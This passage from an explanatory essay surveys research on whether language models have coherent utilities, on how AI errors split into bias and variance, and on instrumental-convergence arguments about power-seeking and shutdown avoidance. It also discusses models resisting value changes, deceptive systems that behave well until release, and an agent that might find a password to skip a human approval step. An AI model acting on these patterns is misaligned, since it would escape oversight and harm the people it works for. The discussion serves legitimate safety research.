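People nevertheless work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions about which goals are reasonable and which mistakes are typical. For example, if someone loses a game of chess, we usually assume that they wanted to win. It is unclear how well such assumptions apply to an AI system, whose mistakes may not resemble ours. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also relies on a normative assumption, that agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

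Evidence about what a system knows can rule out some explanations for its behavior. If the keys-and-chests agent could reliably follow instructions that required knowing that spare keys are useless, ignorance would be a poor explanation for why it collects them. It might still be following a habit from training, so an investigator would also want to know what its training rewarded and how its network responds to a key.

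## Do today's AI systems act as expected-utility maximisers?

Researchers can ask a language model to choose between the same two outcomes many times, starting a new conversation each time so that it can't remember its earlier answers and try to match them. They can't do this with a person. Several groups have used this method to test whether a utility function fits the models' choices. Others have tested whether that function predicts anything else the models do.

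### Fitting utilities to a questionnaire

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because the order can affect the answer.

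To turn the answers into utilities, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity that follows a bell curve. Let $m_x$ and $v_x$ be the mean and variance for outcome $x$, and $m_y$ and $v_y$ those for outcome $y$. The model should then choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi(z), \quad\text{with}\quad z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. The researchers fit the means and variances to bring the predicted percentages as close as possible to the observed ones. If the model's preferences are coherent, the fitted utilities should also predict its choices in pairs that were left out of the fitting.

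Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes matched those choices 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. They tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to have a better fit and fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by coin toss.

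More capable models also followed the expected-utility formula more closely. If a model's utilities for \$100 and for nothing are 0.8 and −0.4, the formula gives an even chance of either a utility of 0.2. The difference between a lottery's fitted utility and the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities shrank as models improved, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

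Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and larger models were more opposed to changes in their own values. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that AI systems are acquiring goals and values of their own. The newest models they tested date from 2024, making them at least about two years older than the leading models of late 2026.

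### What a forced answer leaves out

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o valued lives from different countries equally when it rated them on a scale with a neutral midpoint. When the researchers removed the midpoint, a ranking of countries appeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 24 models. When asked about their preferences and allowed to answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of those answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

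Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign that a model's preferences satisfy the completeness axiom, but someone with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would also name one if forced to, and could do so predictably by always saying "egg". To detect a preferential gap, a researcher would have to let the model decline to choose, then improve one option slightly and see whether the model still declines.

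The forced answers are still not noise, since random answers fit a utility function much worse. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) addresses a harder question, whether the fitted utilities stay consistent when the outcomes change. It took outcomes from the same list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, ordered from least to most attractive. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised them, and GPT-5.5 checked the order. Discarding unclear cases left 100 ladders. The study then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times.

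If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same statement. So as the versions improve, the model should never choose them less often. The table shows how often this held for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family across all seven versions:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
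| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues found that, among three models released in 2026, letting a model reason before it answered helped more than using a larger model, and the largest was not the most consistent. These results cast doubt on the idea that coherence simply rises with scale.

The test is strict, however, because even a fall from 50% to 48% between two neighbouring versions counts as a failure. If each of a ladder's six steps had an independent 95% chance of going the right way, only about 74% of ladders would pass. GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning may therefore be fairly consistent from one step to the next. A utility function can predict most choices between very different outcomes and still get many comparisons between similar outcomes wrong.

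Models are less consistent when they give numerical values than when they make choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge what a person would pay for flights, flats and hotels. If the person would pay \$300 for one flight and \$250 for another, they should be indifferent between keeping the first flight and swapping it for the second plus \$50. The models' answers were far from consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, these results are better evidence of how reliably a model can act on a person's behalf than of any goals of its own.

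### Testing the axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether several families of models satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't, in every family and at every size. Tak and colleagues judged the non-reasoning models too inconsistent for any further analysis of their utilities.

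They then studied Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from 2025, in more detail. In one type of question, it had to choose between a guaranteed \$5 and a 10% chance of \$100, which is worth \$10 on average. With reasoning turned on, it behaved almost exactly like a maximiser of expected money, switching from the guaranteed sum to the gamble close to the point where their average values were equal. It also showed little sign of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

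The AI system did strongly favour a known 50% chance of winning over an unknown chance. An expected-utility maximiser could have this preference if it thought the unknown chance was probably below 50%. But it couldn't consistently keep the preference if winning and losing were swapped, because the unknown chances of winning before and after the swap can't both be below 50%.

A short prompt could change these preferences completely. When Tak and colleagues told the model to imagine being even mildly afraid, it never gambled. A prompt about anger made it gamble more, even when the guaranteed sum was worth more than the gamble on average. Its choices became only slightly less consistent with the axioms, so a utility function could still fit its choices under the fear prompt, but it would be a different function. Predicting what such a model will do therefore requires knowing the text it has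 just been given as well as its usual preferences.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between investments. One option might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. In open-weight models, the researchers could read the score the network gives each possible answer. At the usual temperature setting, an answer whose score is 1 higher than another's is $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as likely to be chosen. They show that this rule has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, with the scores as utilities.

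They tested twelve models, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, on six measures of rationality:

| Measure | What the model should do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Prefer a higher return at the same risk | Perfect or nearly so |
| Transitivity | Rank the assets without circles | Perfect or nearly so |
| Continuity | Respond smoothly to small changes | Perfect or nearly so |
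| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | Not among the weakest |
| Reflexivity | Treat identical options equally, wherever they appear | Among the weakest |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two assets when a worse one joins them | Among the weakest |

Suppose a model chooses asset A three times as often as asset B. Adding an asset that is clearly worse than both should leave that ratio unchanged, but in the researchers' tests it often changed. An option's position in the list could also affect how strongly a model favoured it. The ranking of the assets usually stayed the same, so these errors mattered mainly when two options were almost equally good.

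Two of the names are misleading. Completeness here means only that the model gives a valid answer, so a model with a preferential gap could get a perfect score. The condition about irrelevant alternatives is different from the independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries. Breaking that condition doesn't by itself show that a model violates expected utility theory.

All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were averse to risk, though to different degrees, whereas Qwen3-4B was nearly neutral after reasoning about small sums. The two results are compatible, because the tasks differed and the twelve models had to answer immediately. Risk aversion is also consistent with maximising expected utility, since an extra dollar may be worth less to an agent that already has many. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open-weight model to have levels of risk aversion they chose, and its choices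 closely matched the targets, so a developer can change a model's default attitude to risk.

### Will a model work for what it prefers?

An expected-utility maximiser acts on its preferences as well as reporting them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models for this, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The strongest models available at the time were too expensive for them to test, and all seven were at least six months old by December 2026.

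They began by repeating Mazeika and colleagues' method with four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. This gave 28 sets of utilities, one for each combination of model and kind of outcome. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and the least accurate set predicted 88.9%. These models therefore had very coherent preferences by the standard of *Utility Engineering*.

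The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome was from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it was from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which version each came from.

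Across 8,400 comparisons, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, leaving out ties. The margin of error included 50%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% |
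| A strong appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

Comparing preferred with less preferred outcomes isn't decisive on its own, because a model that values both outcomes at all should do its best for either if effort has no downside. But the appeal for effort improved the models' work over the ordinary prompt in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they clearly weren't doing their best by default. Offering a highly preferred outcome gave no improvement over that prompt. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

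Perhaps the models didn't believe that a sponsor would pay. An agent can care about an outcome and still ignore an offer it thinks is fictional. The models wrote worse entries when an equally fictional sponsor supported something harmful, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, training may have taught them to respond badly to any mention of harm.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that questionnaires of this kind don't find desires that motivate a model, so an alarming set of utilities is not necessarily a safety problem. That conclusion is reasonable for writing quality, but preferences could matter more in what a model recommends or refuses to do. They cite an earlier experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, while the effects on performance were mixed or absent. *Utility Engineering*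 tested behaviour by asking models to name a choice, which is closer to giving advice than to working hard.

Some incentives do affect models' behaviour, including the grader's approval in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues on a late training version of o3. Training had repeatedly rewarded that model for pleasing a grader, but presumably nobody had ever rewarded a model for saving people of one nationality by writing a good essay. Studying what a model's training rewarded may be a more useful way to learn what it will work for than asking what it prefers.

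### Splitting errors into bias and variance

A model that fails to do what people want could be pursuing something else, or it could just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

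Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Take a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. Write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and let the error be the squared distance from the correct list. A right answer then has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2. If a model answers A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, its average error is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. Its average answer is $(0.4, 0.6, 0, 0)$, so

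$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-0.4)^2 + (0-0.6)^2 = 0.72,$$

and the remaining 0.48 is variance. Here are some other possibilities:

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 99%, B 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

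The second and third models are wrong equally often, but the second keeps making the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version of this split and report similar results with squared errors.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. On tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of the error came from variance. Harder tasks usually take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Variance still accounted for a larger share of the error in attempts with longer reasoning, though these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

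The effect of size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors. The share of error due to variance fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

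Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

### The dispute over the Hot Mess study

RobertM, in the online post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure the size of the error. For example, the model in the last row of the table is almost always right, yet 99% of its tiny error comes from variance. It also makes the same mistake every time it goes wrong, so even a rare but deliberate choice of B would look like inconsistency.

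RobertM adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In the imitation task, the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not a wrong goal, so it is weak evidence about misaligned superintelligence. A commenter points out that random behaviour can be optimal. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to pick each move at random, with equal probability, and an observer who expected the same move in every round would mistake this strategy for confusion.

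A separate objection to the finding about reasoning length, raised in *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, is that the questions themselves could explain it. A short argument may support only one or two answers to a question, while longer arguments could make any of them look plausible. Longer attempts would then spread over more answers, whichever model was reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

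Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, agreed that parts of its blog summary were sloppy and revised them to make clear that the measure concerns only the share of error that comes from variance. But Sohl-Dickstein defends the research itself. In two of the three experiments on size, variance made up a larger share of error in more capable systems, and the result for longer tasks was very robust. AI companies work hard to reduce total error but put little effort into changing how it divides between bias and variance, so measured trends may be a better guide to future failures than thought experiments are. Sohl-Dickstein also argues that a deceptive system's errors would count as bias, because it would consistently achieve something people didn't want.

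That last reply works only if the deceptive system misbehaves in the tests. A mesa-optimizer that behaves well until release would make no deliberate errors for the researchers to measure, and its other mistakes could well be random. So the study supports a modest claim about how models fail on tasks with known answers, but gives much weaker evidence about hidden goals.

### Erratic agents that still succeed

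An unreliable agent can still be dangerous if it can try repeatedly. Suppose an attempt to break into a website fails 95% of the time, for a different reason each time. If 100 copies of the agent make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%, even though almost every run would look like a confused failure. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, and a group that size can succeed even if most of its members fail.

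Developers can also remove variance more easily than bias. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but didn't change the bias. If the third model in the table averaged ten answers, its variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.072, and variance's share of the error would drop from 60% to 13%. An agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending an email, but it can often check a plan several times before acting. If the plan serves the wrong goal, those checks will make the agent pursue that goal more reliably.

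Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear correct answers, so a badly chosen reward played little part in the errors. When the reward is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate the errors as models become more capable, because the other sources of error shrink while this one remains.

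## What makes an agent dangerous?

Rationality alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would be irrational for this agent, because either would delay the milk. But nobody knows what goals a very capable AI would have, and some researchers argue that most goals would lead it to do the same dangerous things.

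### Means that suit almost any goal

Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will make more if it keeps running, nobody changes its goal and it controls more metal. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of π has similar reasons to stay on, protect its goal and acquire resources. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that such means make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. If both claims are right, we can predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal.

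Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this by counting options. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to a single end state A, or right, where it can choose between end states B and C. It stays in its end state forever, so in the long run only that state's reward matters. If the three rewards are random draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is the better choice with probability 2/3.

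If a machine can reach $n$ other end states by staying on, being switched off is the best end state with probability $1/(n+1)$.

Nobody knows the distribution from which an AI's rewards will come, so Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" without one. They take any reward function and list every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six shuffles:

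| Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Four of the six shuffles favour going right, and two favour going left. "Most reward functions favour going right" means that, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many of its shuffles favour right as favour left. The two counts can be equal, for instance if all three rewards are the same.

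In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of end states within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's usual score. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that this majority grows with the number of options. In a small environment with a shutdown state and three others in which the agent can stay, at least three quarters of the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards among the states favour avoiding shutdown. For Pac-Man, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million favours immediate death.

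Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward that an agent starting in $s$ can expect if the reward function is $R$, and $\gamma$ is how much it values each step's reward relative to the previous step's. The formula averages over possible reward functions. It subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't control where it already is, and the fraction keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and a state that lets the agent settle in the best of ten states has a power of 10/11.

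These theorems concern optimal agents in a finite world that they can see completely. Even there, in some cases most reward functions favour the less powerful path, because power is an average over reward functions and a few with very large gains can raise it. The most alarming claim, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, is a conjecture that Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results.

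### Biases without guarantees

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, so how much it likes one possible course of history is independent of how much it likes any other. In a single choice between two acts, either act is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the acts are. With more acts or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each have one guaranteed result, and a third has one of two other results, depending on a coin toss. If the agent's desires are random, the average of its desires for the two coin-toss results tends to be middling, so the coin toss is less often the best option. If desires follow a bell curve, the agent chooses the coin toss about 30% of the time and each guaranteed act about 35% of the time.

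An agent's second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it take the first prize. This is again a choice between two end states and one, so if its desires for the three end states come from the same distribution, it keeps its present desires with probability 2/3. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the general claim, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

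The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, which differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin by pulling the trigger. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is therefore likely to pull the trigger.

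These biases make some choices more likely than others, but don't guarantee any of them. Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. Gallow also proves that an agent with random desires and four options has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing each one, including the least power-seeking.

One commenter objected that Gallow was comparing individual plans, when most of the best plans might start with the same step, such as improving technology. Gallow accepts that this favours such steps, but replies that they also make the future less predictable, which counts against them. Gallow doesn't know which bias is stronger. Another commenter pointed out that real agents value similar worlds similarly. An agent that likes paperclips will like a world with a million of them almost as much as a world with a million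 and one. This is a problem for Turner and colleagues too, because shuffling the rewards of a sensible goal mostly produces goals that nobody would have.

### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. His agent maximises expected utility and moves through a decision tree, where choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. We know almost nothing about its utility function, except that it prefers some outcomes to others. The agent's power at any point is the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about from there.

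If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also lets the agent improve on every lottery in the second, whatever the agent wants, the agent is certain to choose it and will even take a small risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this model. A machine that is off can bring about only one lottery, and a running machine could bring about roughly the same one by doing nothing.

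Most real choices open some options and close others, and then the model often gives no answer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table shows the best expected utility for two kinds of agent:

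| | Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Boost one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a position that protects it from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a position that helps it reach the best. Neither position is more powerful in a sense that predicts what both agents will choose. Tarsney proves that every complete ranking of positions by power has this problem.

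The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a lot about agents that could achieve such power, and perhaps rather little about agents in a world like ours, where many others can resist them.

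### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad divides the thesis into three claims:

- Power would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue it to such a degree that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses its own power, with catastrophic results.

Arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, but most writers argue only for the first. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an AI would have no such scruples, or would abandon them for the sake of power. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that even the first claim needs an account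 of what it means to promote a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have offered don't support a dangerous version of the thesis.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose a developer replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting a different number of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so the danger would be easy to fix. A sophisticated agent would presumably notice that these states are much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

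The objection is right about the exact proportions, which depend on how finely the modeller divides up the world. It is less damaging to the basic comparison, because a running machine can bring about more distinct results than a machine that is off, on any sensible way of dividing them.

Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about the agent itself. A person who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if someone swapped the values he gives to the two outcomes. That doesn't mean he came close to becoming a robber, because his values came from his upbringing rather than from chance. Similarly, training doesn't give an AI its goals at random.

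He expects broad training to make badly wrong goals less likely. As evidence, he reports that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for research when asked to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. He also reports that it could explain why collecting keys without opening chests is a mistake. This evidence is weak, because a model can explain a mistake and still make it. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes fetched a useless key even though its instructions stated the real goal, but that error is far less serious than disempowering humanity.

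### Replies on behalf of the thesis

Defenders of the power-seeking argument don't need to assume that an AI's goals are random. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward. But training may produce goals for which power is more useful than it would be for a random goal. Developers want agents that can finish long and varied tasks, and money, computing power and access to other systems help with many of these. Goals learned on small tasks may also grow in scope, just as humans evolved in small groups, yet some try to influence the whole world. However, the same training can teach an agent to respect limits. The outcome depends on which lesson the agent learns better, which a theorem about random goals can't determine.

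Turner and Tadepalli extend the earlier result from optimal agents to "retargetable" ones, whose choices someone can redirect by changing a setting, such as the goal. They consider a range of decision rules, including some in which the agent learns from its environment before choosing. This addresses the objection that no real system is optimal, but not the one about shuffled goals.

The best reply is that the same goals can produce different behaviour as an agent becomes more capable. Suppose a failed attempt to take control is worth 0 to an agent, complete control is worth 1, and leaving things as they are is worth something in between. The agent should make the attempt if its chance of success is greater than the value of leaving things alone. If that value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, 5% of such agents should make the attempt when the chance of success is 5%, and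 95% should when it is 95%. Harmless behaviour by weak systems is therefore poor evidence that strong ones will be harmless. The calculation leaves out any scruples the agent might have, as Thorstad would point out. The bias towards power-seeking doesn't have to be large to be a concern. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

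### Grading the features of an agent

The milk-delivering agent is safe because its goal is small and soon over, and the robbery-averse philosopher because he weighs other things. A definition that only sorts systems into agents and non-agents misses such differences. Several researchers have therefore proposed lists of features that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The AI researcher Richard Ngo lists six:

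- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: its parts all work towards the plan it judges best.
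- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these six traits, and a satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic has a little consequentialism. A system that answers difficult scientific questions could be very intelligent without planning much or pursuing particular outcomes. The goal itself also matters, since a system with all six traits might aim to remain subordinate to people.

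Other lists pay more attention to how people use a system. Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features of increasingly agentic systems: how little people specify about how to reach a goal, how much the system affects the world without a person in between, how goal-directed it is, and how far ahead it plans. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) profile each system by its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals, and its generality, so that regulators can treat different kinds of agents differently.

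Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, adds minimum requirements for counting as an agent. A system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. These requirements exclude thermostats and basic chatbots, which the textbook definition includes. Bent then grades the remaining systems on five dimensions.

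Suppose a company tells a coding agent to make its website faster and leaves it running overnight. The agent can change the code, run tests and search the web, and it keeps notes on what it has tried. A person has to approve its changes before they go live. The table shows how each proposal applies to this agent. It also includes a proposal by Bengio and colleagues (2025) for building capable systems that are not agents.

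| Proposal | What it asks about | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence, flexibility | High on planning and flexibility, low on scale if it cares only about this website |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecified methods, direct impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning | High on the first, since it chooses its own method; the approval step limits its direct impact |
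| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Fairly autonomous overnight, with limited efficacy until someone approves its work |
| Bent | Three minimum requirements, then environmental interaction, learning, autonomy, goal complexity and coherence over time | Passes the entrance test; its notes give it some coherence over time |
| Bengio and colleagues | Whether the system needs goals at all | Replace it with a system that predicts what each change would do, and let people choose |

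If the company drops the approval step, the agent's impact becomes more direct and its efficacy rises, but Ngo's six traits stay the same. The lists thus measure both what kind of system the agent is and how much its owners let it do. The company can change the latter overnight. None of the lists directly covers what the agent would do if the approval step got in its way. It might wait until morning, or it might look for a password that lets it publish the changes itself. Predicting this requires testing the agent or knowing what it values besides a fast website.

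### Capable systems without goals

Bengio and colleagues call their proposed system a Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would attach probabilities to their conclusions. The system would be designed to explain the world, with no goal of changing it. People could use it for research, or to check the actions of an AI agent and block any that are too likely to cause harm.

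The theorems about world-models don't show that anything with a model of its world must be an agent, so they don't rule out a system that has only some parts of agency. People already rely on others for some of these parts. Someone who asks a consultant for a plan chooses the goal and carries out the plan, and the consultant does only the thinking.

One difficulty with the proposal is that an AI consultant can have ulterior motives, and developers may find it hard to train a powerful planner without accidentally giving it goals of its own. Another is that people can easily turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes today's agents as systems converted in this way. A model that only maps prompts to responses becomes part of an agent when a developer puts it in a loop where it repeatedly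 observes, reasons and acts while building up a memory. Since agents can do more paid work than question-answering systems, companies have a strong reason to build them. A Scientist AI therefore seems more promising as a check on agents than as a complete replacement for them.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a simpler measure than any of these lists, called the time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Levine reports that it had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026.

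The sixteen hours are how long a person would take, and the AI may take much less. The figure also doesn't mean that the system works reliably for sixteen hours. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, each with an independent 50% chance of success, only about one project in a thousand would finish without a failure. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better.

The time horizon leaves out almost everything in the lists above, and it doesn't measure how a system would react to someone trying to stop it. The tasks also have clear measures of success and no people working against the system, unlike an attempt to take control of something. The time horizon is still useful for judging danger because it gives a rough idea of which harmful plans a system could carry out alone. If breaking into a certain network would take an expert two days, a system with a horizon of ten minutes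 almost certainly can't do it.

### Do the features come as a package?

Some writers on AI safety deny that agency is a natural kind, a category that exists independently of its usefulness to people, as the chemical elements do. They compare it to personal identity, which the philosopher Derek Parfit thought was only a convenient summary of other facts about a person's mind and body. On this view, "agent" summarises facts about how a system decides and acts. The summary works well for humans but may mislead us about machines in which those facts are combined differently. In particular, people who rely on it are tempted to assume that every agent is on its way to becoming a utility maximiser.

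Foster gives a reason to think these four features now tend to occur together. Earlier software included services that ran for long periods, background programs that acted without prompting, planners that pursued goals, and networked systems that operated in open environments. But each program usually had only some of these properties, or had them only for one narrow job. For example, a program that manages a company's servers can run by itself for years, but its developers specified in advance how it should respond to problems. An agent built on a large language model has all four properties, and it works out how to pursue a goal after someone gives it one, often using tools that nobody prepared it for.

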